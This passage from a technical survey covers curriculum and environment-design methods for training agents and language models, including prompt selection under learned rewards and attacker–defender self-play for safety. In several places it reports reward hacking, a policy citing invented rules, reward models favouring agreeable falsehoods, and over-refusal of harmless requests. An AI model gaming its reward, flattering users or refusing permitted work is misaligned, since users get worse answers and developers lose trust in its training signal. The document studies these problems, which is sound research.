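To test robustness, Rutherford and colleagues ran each trained student on 10,000 random solvable levels and found the small percentage on which it did worst. They then ran it again on those levels, so that bad luck in the first run would not count against it. In JaxNav with one robot, all methods had similar average success over the full set, but sampling for learnability did better on the worst levels. In ordinary mazes, most methods also performed similarly on a hand-designed test set, and sampling for learnability again did better on the worst levels. With several robots in JaxNav, sampling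 for learnability beat domain randomisation, but none of the existing UED methods did.

Rutherford and colleagues gave their algorithm a nearly exact regret score, 1 − p, and let it sample only solvable levels. It then did as well as sampling for learnability in the single-robot tests. Without the restriction to solvable levels, it did badly because the score favoured impossible ones. This suggests that regret is a good target but that the estimates of it are poor.

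Sampling for learnability requires pass-or-fail outcomes, many extra attempts, and a random generator that produces useful levels often enough for the method to find them.

### A new estimate and a denser signal

In some environments, a random generator rarely produces the levels that matter. Suppose each maze contains a key and a locked door. In most random mazes, the student can ignore both and walk around the door. Only a few require the key, and these are the hardest to learn.

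Mead, Lacerda and colleagues propose a new regret estimate for such cases in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. Suppose the value function predicts a return of 0.4 at the start of a maze and 0.9 once the student nears the goal, but the student then fails and gets 0. If the prediction of 0.9 was right and the maze has no randomness, a policy could earn 0.9 on average by repeating the student's moves up to that point and then acting as the student does. The best achievable return is therefore at least 0.9, and the new estimate compares this with the actual return of 0. Positive value loss would score this attempt at about zero, because the student did worse than predicted.

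The full score, called maximised negative advantage, averages such comparisons over different starting points and lengths. A value function can overestimate returns and so give impossible levels high scores. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any level the student has never solved. The score then misses solvable levels that the student always fails, as the earlier estimates did.

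They also return to trained teachers, but their teacher builds each part of the maze just before the student sees it. The teacher receives a reward for each part based on what the student does next, instead of one reward for the whole maze. In ordinary mazes, this teacher roughly matched the replay methods. In 13 × 13 mazes where the test required the key, it did best, while sampling for learnability and replay with the older scores did poorly. Its lead over replay and ACCEL grew in 17 × 17 and 21 × 21 mazes, even when those methods used the new score.

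Every method in these comparisons had the same number of student updates, but training with this teacher took about four times as long as replay or ACCEL. Its advantage at equal training time is therefore less certain. The method also requires knowing which part of the level the student will see next. This is easy in a grid but hard in a three-dimensional game.

### Writing levels as code in Craftax

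Craftax is a much larger test, a survival game in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights through a series of underground floors. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) have a language model write each level as a short program that can change the map, the player's equipment, the rules of combat and the goal.

The DiCode system picks a stored level that the student solves at least half of the time and gives the language model the level's description and the student's recent success rates. The model then writes a variation, for example by removing a ready-made workbench or adding enemies. A fifth of the training always takes place in the original game. The student also gets a large bonus for completing a level's goal. Without the bonus, it collected easy rewards and ignored the goal, so DiCode would have misclassified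 the level as too hard.

After 2 billion steps of play, DiCode reached an average return of 48.55 on unseen worlds. The strongest competitor was ordinary PPO with no curriculum, at 41.59. Replay, sampling for learnability and domain randomisation did not beat it. These three methods were at a disadvantage because they could choose only the random seed that determines the terrain, while DiCode could change almost anything.

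*Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) then got most of the same benefit without a language model. It uses fixed rules and a hand-made map of which achievements depend on which. It starts practice from stages the student has reached before and favours tasks with high learnability that lead to rewards the student has not yet mastered.

| System | Source | Average return |
|---|---|---|
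| PPO, no curriculum | Mitsides and colleagues | 41.59 |
| DiCode, no information about the student | Mitsides and colleagues | 41.12 |
| DiCode, choosing goals only | Mitsides and colleagues | 42.82 |
| DiCode, 30-billion-parameter model | Mitsides and colleagues | 44.38 |
| DiCode, 80-billion-parameter model | Mitsides and colleagues | 45.88 |
| DiCode, 235-billion-parameter model | Mitsides and colleagues | 48.55 |
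| PPO, no curriculum | Zhu and colleagues | 41.91 |
| Rule-based curriculum | Zhu and colleagues | 46.70 |

The two papers' plain PPO results are close, so comparing the papers is reasonable, though their evaluations of the students differed slightly. The table suggests that DiCode's gain depends on changing the levels and on knowing how the student is doing. Either a language model or a programmer can supply the necessary knowledge of the game. The maximum return is 226, and the rule-based system never earned any achievements on the deepest floors.

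Students with similar average returns can also learn very different skills. Zhu and colleagues compared two curricula written by a smaller language model, one of which blocked tasks until the student had mastered their prerequisites. Average returns were almost identical, at 43.9 and 44.0, but students defeated a gnome warrior in 15% of games without the restriction and in under 2% with it. The restriction required 30% success at entering the mines before allowing tasks that depended on it. No student in the early runs got above 20%, so the curriculum could never directly target 27 of the game's 67 achievements.

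### Goal misgeneralisation and rare levels

These experiments test whether UED makes a student more capable, while Abdel Sadek and colleagues study whether it makes the student pursue the right goal. In one of their examples, a mouse in a maze is rewarded for reaching cheese, which is almost always in the top-left corner during training. A policy that goes to the cheese and one that goes to the corner therefore behave almost identically. If the cheese is usually elsewhere after deployment, the policy that goes to the corner will skilfully navigate to the wrong place.

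Here "go to the corner" is a proxy goal. Unlike a proxy reward, it is never used as the training reward, which is always for cheese. A level separates the two goals if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal does badly on the true one. Suppose separating levels make up a share α of training and a share β of deployment, and such a policy can lose more than C in true return on each of them. Returns lie between 0 and 1.

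The first theorem concerns ordinary training on a fixed distribution of levels, which may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If α ≤ ε, at least one such policy is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best true return there. The proof is that a policy that pursues the proxy goal loses at most 1 on the separating levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss in training is at most α.

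The second theorem is a guarantee for minimax regret: if a policy's largest regret is within ε of the minimum, its true return in deployment is within ε of the best possible, whatever α and β are. This follows from the equivalence described earlier. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle have zero regret everywhere, so the minimum is zero and a policy within ε of it has regret of at most ε on every level.

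For example, suppose 1% of training levels and 90% of deployment levels separate the goals, and training tolerates a 5% shortfall. For simplicity, reaching the cheese always earns a reward of 1.

| Policy | Average return in training | Largest regret | Average return in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cheese | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Goes to the corner | 0.99 | 1 | 0.1 |

The corner policy's shortfall in training is only 0.01, well within the tolerance of 0.05. A teacher that maximises regret would choose only the separating levels, where this policy earns 0. To reduce its largest regret to 0.05, the student would have to learn to go to the cheese. Ordinary training would also rule out the corner policy if more than 5% of levels separated the goals.

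The first theorem shows only that training can accept the wrong policy, not that it will find it. Whether training finds that policy depends on which goal the network learns more easily, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also ran experiments.

### Results in three grid worlds

The experiments used three 13 × 13 grid worlds and varied the share of separating levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The trained policies were then tested on separating levels.

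| World | Ordinary levels | Separating levels | Share needed by domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

In the third environment, opening a chest earns a reward but takes one key. Collecting every key is sensible when keys are scarce, but when they are plentiful, a policy that has learned to value keys for their own sake wastes time collecting keys it cannot use.

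At shares below those in the last column, domain randomisation produced policies that did well on ordinary levels but pursued the proxy goal on separating ones, so they had learned the wrong goal rather than failed to learn the task. In the dish world, the researchers made this more likely by including the dish's position six times in the policy's input and the cheese's position once.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared domain randomisation with two regret-based methods, robust level replay and ACCEL. Each regret-based method used either an estimate of regret, based on the highest return seen so far on a level, or exact regret, from a program that calculated the best possible return. With cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal when 1% of levels separated the goals, while domain randomisation needed 10%. Robustness generally improved with better teachers.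 ACCEL with exact regret was highly robust in all three worlds, even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals. Replay with estimated regret was the least robust of the regret-based methods overall. The regret-based methods made as many policy updates as domain randomisation but took about twice as long.

In keys and chests, unlike the other environments, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation. Suppose the student collects one chest on a separating level where it could collect three. With so few chests, it may never have collected more than one, so its estimated regret is zero although its true regret is two. On ordinary levels, chests are common enough for an occasional lucky attempt to collect three, so estimated regret is higher. The teacher therefore concentrates on ordinary levels, which cannot correct the student's goal. The problem was worse for ACCEL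 than for replay, apparently because editing levels let ACCEL optimise the misleading estimate more freely.

A teacher also has to be able to find separating levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could move walls but not move the cheese out of the corner. ACCEL could therefore copy and vary a separating level that the random generator had produced, but could not create the first one. When edits could move the cheese anywhere, ACCEL learned the right goal even with no separating levels in the original distribution.

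### What could carry over to language models

The teacher in these experiments doesn't need a description of the proxy goal. This makes the method attractive for language models, because developers can't list every wrong goal that fits their training data. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also expect more capable models to be better at finding rare levels that expose a wrong goal. DiCode offers some indirect support for this. Larger language models wrote more useful levels in that work, but the levels were for teaching skills, not correcting goals.

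The main obstacle is the assumption that the reward is correct on the rare levels. Suppose the true goal is a correct answer, the proxy goal is agreement with the user, and 1% of prompts contain a mistake by the user. If the reward comes from an answer key, an agreeable policy has high regret on those prompts, and a good teacher would choose them more often. But if it comes from a reward model that scores agreement at 1 and a correction at 0.8, in line with the preference for agreeable falsehoods that Sharma and colleagues found, the agreeable policy has no measured regret on those prompts, so the teacher has no reason to choose them. A policy that corrects the user has a measured regret of 0.2, so the teacher may choose those prompts more often and train the policy to agree, in which case UED would strengthen the proxy goal.

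The strongest results above also relied on exact regret, which is unavailable for open-ended requests. A teacher has to estimate it from sampled answers instead, and the keys-and-chests result shows that selection based on such an estimate can do worse than random selection.

Finally, some situations that separate the goals may be impossible to reproduce before deployment. A model that manages a company's accounts might behave differently once it controls real money, and a teacher that only writes prompts could not create that situation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't cover these cases and point to other work in which an agent learns to ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations.

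## Adapting prompts under a learned reward

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) notes that preference reward models remain attractive for open-ended tasks, which no program can check. When a developer applies UED to such tasks, the reward model scores the policy's answers, and those scores also determine which prompts the policy trains on.

### How eva works

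The system that Ye and colleagues built on this idea is called eva. They started with Gemma-2-9B-it, a 9-billion-parameter model that Google had already tuned to follow instructions, and 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection written mostly by people. An 8-billion-parameter reward model called ArmoRM supplied the scores. After one ordinary round of DPO, a round of eva went like this:

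1. The policy writes six answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores them.
2. The gap between the highest and lowest scores serves as the prompt's estimated regret.
3. The system draws a quarter of the prompts at random, with probability proportional to the gap. A prompt with a gap of 0.6 is three times as likely to come up as one with a gap of 0.2.
4. A language model rewrites each of these prompts several times. It may add a constraint, ask for more reasoning steps, replace general terms with specific ones, or write a new prompt inspired by the old one.
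5. The new training set takes 80% of its prompts from the rewritten ones and 20% from the originals.
6. The policy answers the new prompts, and DPO trains it to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one.

Like ACCEL, eva edits levels with high estimated regret, but this version doesn't check the gaps of the rewritten prompts before using them.

A second version updates the prompts continuously. It uses RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer with the average of the other answers to the same prompt. At each step, the system takes the half of the batch with the largest gaps, writes four variations on each prompt and stores them. Once the store is full, half of every batch comes from it.

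### How much the choice of prompts contributes

The main test was Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The first round of DPO raised the win rate from 41.3% to 51.6%, and a second round with eva raised it to 60.1%. The second round added training as well as better prompts, so the useful comparison is between eva and other ways to run a second round.

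| Second round of DPO | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 51.6% |
| Rewritten prompts, favouring small gaps | 52.3% |
| Rewritten prompts, favouring high variance in scores | 54.8% |
| Large-gap prompts without rewriting | 55.3% |
| Rewritten prompts, chosen uniformly | 57.5% |
| New human prompts | 59.8% |
| eva | 60.1% |

Rewriting uniformly sampled prompts accounts for 5.9 of the 8.5 points eva gained, and choosing prompts by their gaps adds the other 2.6. New human prompts did almost as well as eva, but with three other training algorithms, eva beat them by 1.2 to 6.1 points.

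A difference of 2.6 points is not very reliable. With 500 requests, the sampling error on a single win rate is about 2 points, and the authors list only one random seed. With six scores, the standard deviation always lies between 29% and 50% of the gap, so the variance and gap rules should favour many of the same prompts. Yet their results differ by 5.3 points, twice the difference between eva and uniform choice. Variance grows with the square of the spread, which concentrates training on fewer prompts. Either the degree of concentration matters a great deal, or differences of several points can arise by chance.

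With RLOO, eva raised the win rate from 52.6% to 62.4%, but the first figure comes from training on 10,000 prompts and the second from training on 30,000. With 10,000 prompts, eva reached 57.3%. More impressively, eva used a sixth as many human prompts to nearly match ordinary RLOO trained on 60,000 prompts from the original collection, which reached 62.7%.

Gains shrank over three successive rounds of eva with DPO, which reached 60.1%, 62.0% and 62.2%. Ye and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that harder prompts may be too difficult for the policy to answer or for the reward model to judge.

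Better reward models helped a little. With an algorithm called SPPO, replacing a 0.4-billion-parameter reward model with an 8-billion-parameter one raised the Arena-Hard win rate from 58.9% to 60.2%. With DPO, replacing ArmoRM with a 27-billion-parameter model raised it only from 60.1% to 60.3%. The same reward model chose the prompts and scored the answers for training, so we can't tell from these figures whether the gains came from better prompt selection, better scoring, or both.

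### What AI judges leave open

AI judges scored the answers on all of these benchmarks, and such judges can favour longer answers. After training with the DPO version of eva, answers on Arena-Hard were about 13% longer. On AlpacaEval 2, the win rate rose from 51.7% to 55.5%, but only from 55.0% to 55.4% after a correction for length, so length seems to explain most of that gain. It can't explain all of eva's gains, because with RLOO the length-corrected rate rose from 54.2% to 61.0%.

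Scores on tests with known answers changed little. Over successive rounds, eva shifted its prompts towards mathematics and coding, and an AI judge rated the policy higher in both subjects. Yet after a round of eva with DPO, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, went from 24.6% to 24.3%. These accuracies are surprisingly low for a model of this kind, so the test's format may have hidden an improvement. Scores on tests of general knowledge and truthfulness also barely changed.

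A judge can also share a reward model's weaknesses. The policy described earlier, which learned to cite invented platform rules, did extremely well on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts. The results for eva are good evidence that AI judges prefer its answers, but weaker evidence about what people would prefer.

### A policy that writes its own prompts

Later systems train the prompt-writer too. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes several such systems, which differ in how they reward writing prompts and answering them. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) use no collection of prompts. A single 3-billion-parameter Llama model alternates between writing prompts and answering them. It earns the reward model's score for its answers, and it earns more for a prompt when the answers to it score badly.

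Because this objective doesn't account for the best achievable score, it led a maze-building teacher to put the goal out of reach. Something similar happened here. After 1,000 rounds of training, one of the model's prompts asked for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank. After 1,500 rounds, another asked for a complete new programming language in under 1,000 characters. The model began both answers by saying that the task was extremely hard, if not impossible.

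Some runs degenerated completely. With one reward model, the policy learned to answer most requests in Python, whatever the user wanted. Kuba and colleagues fixed this by having the original model rate each exchange for the clarity of the request and the usefulness of the answer, and adding that rating to the rewards for both roles. The game is no longer zero-sum with this change, so the minimax argument doesn't apply, but they report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

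On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o compared the trained models with the original one. A model compared with itself would win a third of the time, because ties count separately. The model trained by self-play with the quality rating won 40.6% of comparisons, about the same as the one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on existing prompts (40.9%). Adding self-play after that training raised the win rate to 43.1% with the quality rating, but lowered it slightly, to 40.0%, without the rating.

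The choice of reward model mattered more than the source of the prompts. With the reward model that led to the Python answers, higher rewards did not improve AlpacaEval results for any method, including training on existing prompts.

### When the largest gap is a mistake

A large gap in a learned reward may only reflect a mistake by the reward model. For example, the model might score the answers to prompt A correctly but give very different scores to equally good answers to prompt B.

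| Prompt | True quality of answers | Reward model's scores | True gap | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | All 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 |

A teacher that always chooses the prompt with the largest gap picks B. One that draws prompts in proportion to their gaps, as eva does, picks B 57% of the time. DPO then trains the policy to prefer the answer to B that scores 0.9. This does no harm on B, where all the answers are equally good, but the policy also learns to produce whatever feature led to the high score, such as a confident tone, and may use it on prompts where a more cautious answer would be better.

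Repeated selection makes this worse. Suppose 10% of prompts are like B, with an estimated gap of 0.8, and the rest have a gap of 0.4. Drawing prompts in proportion to the gap doubles the odds of getting one like B. If rewriting preserves the flaw and the gaps stay the same, the share of such prompts grows from 10% to 18% after one round, 31% after two and 47% after three. With uniform selection, the share would stay at 10%.

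Training changes the gaps. Once the policy gives only the overrated kind of answer to prompt B, every answer scores 0.9, the gap disappears and the teacher switches to other prompts. Prompt B then looks mastered, so the teacher has no signal to select it again and correct the mistake.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula that helps explain why a teacher would favour large gaps. During reinforcement learning, reward rises at a rate proportional to the standard deviation of scores among answers to the same prompt. With one constant fitted on a single run, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the gains in 318 runs. A teacher that favours a wide spread of scores should therefore raise reward quickly, but on prompt B the whole increase would be error.

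The same report uses a related formula to predict whether a behaviour will spread, based on how common it is at the start and how much better it scores than the alternatives. Measurements taken before training correctly predicted whether misbehaviours such as unnecessary formatting would grow or shrink under different rewards. A developer could take the same measurements on the prompts a teacher selects and catch some known flaws before they spread.

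Reward models make enough mistakes for this to matter. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that covers diverse preferences, a leading 8-billion-parameter reward model ranked pairs of answers correctly about 70% of the time. Reward models also could not reliably pick the best of several answers, which eva's estimate requires.

One possible check is to pick the best and worst answers with one reward model and measure the gap between them with another. If the two models' errors were independent, the measured gap on prompt B would average zero. This check would miss errors that both models share, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that even separately pretrained reward models share some.

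### Evidence from large-scale prompt selection

In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) found reward hacking while choosing prompts for ByteDance models of about 25 billion and 150 billion parameters. Adding five million prompts to the original one million did not improve the results. Performance peaked at around 3,500 training steps and then declined.

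Their reward model compared each answer with a reference answer and gave it a score between 0 and 1, where 0.5 meant the two were equally good. On about 90% of the new prompts, the policy's answer scored above 0.5. When the researchers read the answers, they found that many of the high-scoring ones exploited the reward model and were worse than the reference. This problem became more frequent and more severe as scores increased.

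Shen and colleagues therefore kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, after adjusting for differences between subjects. They also trained first on coding and mathematics, where checks against known answers are harder to exploit. Together, these changes raised the overall test score by 1.1 points compared with training on the original prompts.

Choosing the prompts with the lowest scores resembles choosing those with the highest regret, with the reference answer in place of the best achievable one. A low score means that a better answer exists, much as a gap between PAIRED's two students means that a maze is solvable. An impossible request should score about 0.5, because neither answer succeeds, so this rule should not repeat the mistake of picking mazes with unreachable goals.

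These findings are about high scores rather than large gaps, but they indirectly support the worry about eva because an overrated best answer can create a large gap.

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) pose a more direct challenge in *R.I.P*. They used the same reward model as eva but treated a large gap as a sign of a bad prompt. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write 64 answers to each of 20,000 real user prompts and took the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for DPO. They then kept a prompt only if its gap was below the median and its worst answer was above the median in both score and length, which removed 77% of the prompts.

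Training on the remaining 4,538 prompts instead of the full set raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.4% to 57.8% and the Arena-Hard score from 37.9 to 43.1. The method also raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 25.2% to 34.6% on a dataset of answers rated by people, so its benefits can't come only from avoiding a reward model's mistakes.

Favouring small gaps helps here but did badly for eva. One reason may be that the prompts differ. Raw user logs contain fragments and nonsense, while eva started from a curated collection and rewrote the prompts it chose. The number of answers also matters. If scores are normally distributed, the expected gap is about 2.5 standard deviations with six answers and 4.7 with 64. The larger gap depends more on extreme scores, where the reward model's mistakes are more likely to dominate.

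The gap was also only one of three filters. Two large language models rated 22.9% of the original prompts as low quality. Filtering by the gap alone lowered that share to 17.7%, while filtering by the worst answer's score lowered it to 10.4%. Yu and colleagues note that prompts with large gaps were not necessarily bad. Many were technical requests that left out details, so the answers reflected different guesses about what the user wanted. Some of that regret is irreducible, as with the request to "make this shorter".

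A large gap can therefore mean that a prompt is useful, vague or misjudged. Researchers could find out how often each occurs by comparing the gaps on selected prompts with the gaps on the same prompts under a gold reward model. None of these studies reports such a comparison.

### Retraining the reward model on the new prompts

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that eva can produce prompts unlike those their fixed reward model was trained on, and suggest retraining the reward model as the prompts change. Iterated RLHF already collects comparisons of the policy's new answers, and joint training would also collect comparisons of answers to the teacher's new prompts.

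In the example, people would compare the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to prompt B and choose each about half the time. Retraining would therefore shrink B's gap towards zero, and the teacher would stop choosing it. On prompt A, people would usually prefer the better answer, so the gap would remain. The teacher would direct human effort to the prompts where a reward model error would do the most damage.

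Some evidence suggests that varied prompts are a good use of labels. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) trained reward models on solutions to mathematics problems and found that a given amount of data helped more when it covered more questions than when it included more solutions to each question.

Several groups have trained reward models against deliberately misleading answers. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to generate answers that expose a reward model's mistakes, then adds those answers to the reward model's training data. The resulting reward models were harder to exploit and led to better policies. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the policy to earn high scores while training the reward model to give that policy low scores, which counteracts overestimated rewards.

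In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), an AI judge preferred policies trained with adversarially trained reward models to those trained with the original reward model. The reward model with the strongest adversarial training produced better policies than the original, even though it had a higher error on ordinary held-out data.

These methods look for misleading answers rather than prompts, so they support joint training only indirectly. Retraining also brings the reward model closer to its raters' judgments, which may be wrong. If raters prefer an agreeable falsehood on the new prompts, the retrained reward model will score it higher too.

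### The same loop for safety training

Developers use a similar loop to make models safer. An attacker model writes prompts meant to draw harmful answers, a defender model responds, and a classifier labels each response as harmful or harmless. Developers then train the defender to respond safely to the prompts that succeeded.

Samvelyan's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, applies ideas from UED and related fields to games and then to language models. For language models, an evolutionary search repeatedly varies prompts to build a diverse collection that draws undesirable answers from the target model, which can then be trained on that collection. Samvelyan reports that the method helped evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

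Attack prompts should be diverse because a defender learns little from a thousand versions of the same prompt. *Active Attacks* (2025) observes that attackers trained on a classifier's score often settle on a few kinds of prompt that reliably work. It periodically retrains the target on the prompts found so far, so that they stop earning reward and the attacker has to find different ones.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train a single model as both attacker and defender at the same time. Against a fixed defender, 86.3% of the attacker's prompts relied on the same tactic. When the defender trained too, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of prompts.

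Liu and colleagues prove that if this game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to every prompt is safe according to the reward model. They assume that a refusal always scores 0 and that a negative score means a response is unsafe. The defender could refuse everything, so its average score at equilibrium is at least 0. The attacker chooses the prompts whose responses score lowest, so no prompt can lead to a response that scores below 0.

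The proof also allows a useless equilibrium in which the defender refuses every request and the attacker sends only harmful ones, where refusal is the best response. Neither can gain by changing. The attacker minimises the defender's score rather than maximising its regret, so it has no reason to send a harmless request that the defender wrongly refuses. A regret-maximising attacker would send one, because a helpful answer would score higher than the refusal.

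The practical system, Self-RedTeam, addresses this by starting from 26,000 prompts, half of them harmless, and by also rewarding the attacker when the defender refuses a harmless request. To preserve general ability, the model also trains on 30,000 of its original answers to ordinary and harmless prompts.

The table gives results for five models before and after this training. The harmful requests are disguised to look innocent, and the harmless ones resemble them.

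| Model | Harmful answers to harmful requests | Harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 87% → 54% | 99% → 97% | 21.1% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86% → 49% | 99% → 98% | 33.4% → 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74% → 37% | 99% → 97% | 36.9% → 38.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% → 21% | 98% → 94% | 24.7% → 21.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety training removed | 99% → 24% | 99% → 81% | 19.7% → 16.3% |

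The Qwen models became much safer, with little increase in refusals of harmless requests and little loss of general quality. The Llama models' safety improved more, but they also refused more harmless requests and lost more general quality. The ordinary Llama model's refusal rate on the harmless requests rose from 1.6% to 6.4%, but on a different test of harmless prompts that merely sound risky, it answered slightly more often after training.

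Adapting the prompts seems to have reduced harmful answers. With the same extra examples of ordinary answers, the 14-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 51% of the disguised requests after training on a fixed set of harmful and harmless prompts, compared with 37% after self-play. The model trained on fixed prompts also answered slightly more of the harmless requests, at 98.8% compared with 96.9%. Without the extra examples, self-play reduced harmful answers further, to 27%, but the AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell to 21.0%. Self-play alone took 44–48% longer than training on fixed prompts, but the total times were about equal when both included the extra examples.

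The classifier's mistakes could add to over-refusal. If it wrongly labels a harmless answer as harmful, the attacker earns reward for prompts that lead to such answers, and the defender learns to avoid giving them. To check whether the safety gains depended on one classifier, Liu and colleagues trained a model with a different classifier and tested it with the original. They also used other judges for some evaluations. The gains held up, which is good evidence that the defender had not just learned to exploit the classifier it was trained with, though it doesn't rule out mistakes that the classifiers share.

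The trained models were also far from the equilibrium in the theorem. Against an automated attacker that adapts over several turns of conversation, the three Qwen models failed in 76–88% of cases before training and 62–80% after.

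## Choosing and generating tasks with checkable answers

When a teacher uses a learned reward model to choose prompts, a large gap between the scores of different answers may only reflect the reward model's error. Checking the answers with a program removes most of this problem. On a solvable task, regret is the policy's failure rate, which a developer can estimate from the answers the policy already writes during training. Programs can also generate new problems, for example by lengthening a list the policy must sort.

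This helps explain why UED's ideas have spread fastest in mathematics and programming. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) treats every question in a reasoning dataset as a level and notes that developers of large models have adopted similar rules for choosing questions. Moonshot trained Kimi k1.5 on questions sampled in proportion to its failure rate on them, and Meta filtered out questions that gave Llama 4 no learning signal.

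### Why tasks of middling difficulty teach most

Most of the systems below train with GRPO, the variant of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt, or with a close relative. In GRPO, an answer's advantage is

(its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

The table shows the result for groups of eight answers, where a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0.

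| Correct answers | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.66 |
| 2 of 8 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.87 |
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.66 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

If all eight answers are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task. A policy with a 1% success rate fails all eight attempts 92% of the time, and one with a 10% success rate does so 43% of the time. At a 50% success rate, the answers are all correct or all wrong less than 1% of the time.

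Foster and colleagues prove a more general result for algorithms that subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. For a small training step, the expected improvement on a question is at most its learnability, p(1 − p), times a factor that depends on how strongly the policy's parameters affect its answers. The policy therefore can't learn much from a question with very low learnability unless that factor is very large. Because this is only an upper bound, the policy may also learn little from a question with high learnability.

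Dividing the advantage by the standard deviation weakens the preference for tasks of middling difficulty. *ACTOR-CURATOR* (Gu, Light and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average size of the advantage is then 2√(p(1 − p)), as listed in the last column of the table. At a success rate of 10%, this is 60% of its maximum, while learnability is 36% of its maximum.

*GenEnv* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the average squared size of a single update is proportional to p(1 − p), up to constant factors. But large updates aren't always useful. If a coin toss decides the outcome, the updates are as large as possible but cancel out on average.

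### Selecting from a fixed pool

The simplest method is to discard the useless groups, those in which every answer gets the same reward. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, draws more prompts than it needs, generates a group of answers to each, and keeps only the groups with mixed rewards, repeating this until the batch is full. If only a quarter of the prompts give mixed rewards, DAPO generates an average of four groups for each one it uses.

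LILO also ranks the remaining questions by estimated learnability. For each batch, it draws four times as many questions as it needs, has the policy attempt each one eight times, and trains on the top quarter. Foster and colleagues tested it on models with 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. MATH is a set of competition problems, and ORZ57K is a larger mixture. VinePPO is a version of PPO that estimates advantages from many extra attempts.

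| Algorithm and training set | Test accuracy without LILO | Test accuracy with LILO | Reduction in steps to match the baseline's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, MATH | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5 times |
| PPO, GSM8K | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9 times |
| VinePPO, MATH | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2 times |
| VinePPO, GSM8K | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3 times |
| GRPO, ORZ57K | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5 times |

Counting only training steps overstates LILO's efficiency, because with PPO each LILO step samples four times as many answers. On MATH, PPO with LILO matched the baseline's accuracy in 2.5 times fewer steps but sampled about 1.6 times as many answers. It still took only about half the time, because generating answers was much quicker than training on them, and each step took 280 seconds instead of 220. VinePPO already samples so many answers that LILO made each step only 2.5% longer.

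The gains in final accuracy are modest, and better selection did not fix overfitting. On GSM8K, accuracy on the training questions approached 95% while test accuracy stayed below 60%, and LILO did not change the ratio between the two. Foster and colleagues also tried to improve Oat-Zero-1.5B, which had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning. They found many questions with high learnability in its existing training set, but training on them barely helped.

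The recipe from mazes included keeping a store of high-learnability tasks and refreshing it only occasionally. With language models, this led to massive overfitting, so LILO selects questions again at every step.

Gu and colleagues train a second model, the curator, to choose problems based on their text, so that the policy doesn't have to attempt every candidate. The curator has 0.6 billion parameters and the policy has 3 billion. After each policy update, the system checks whether the policy has become more likely to give the answers that scored above average on each problem. The curator then learns to favour problems where this happened. Using the curator adds about 9% to the training time.

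The table compares the curator with uniform sampling and with PCL, which favours problems with a predicted success rate near 50%. Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle and Zebra is a logic puzzle. ARC-1D tests whether a model can infer a pattern from examples, and MATH500 and AIME 2024 contain competition mathematics.

| Benchmark | Uniform | PCL | Curator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 44.7% | 57.2% | 62.1% |
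| Zebra | 35.1% | 34.1% | 37.6% |
| ARC-1D | 26.7% | 26.4% | 36.4% |
| MATH500 | 83.0% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
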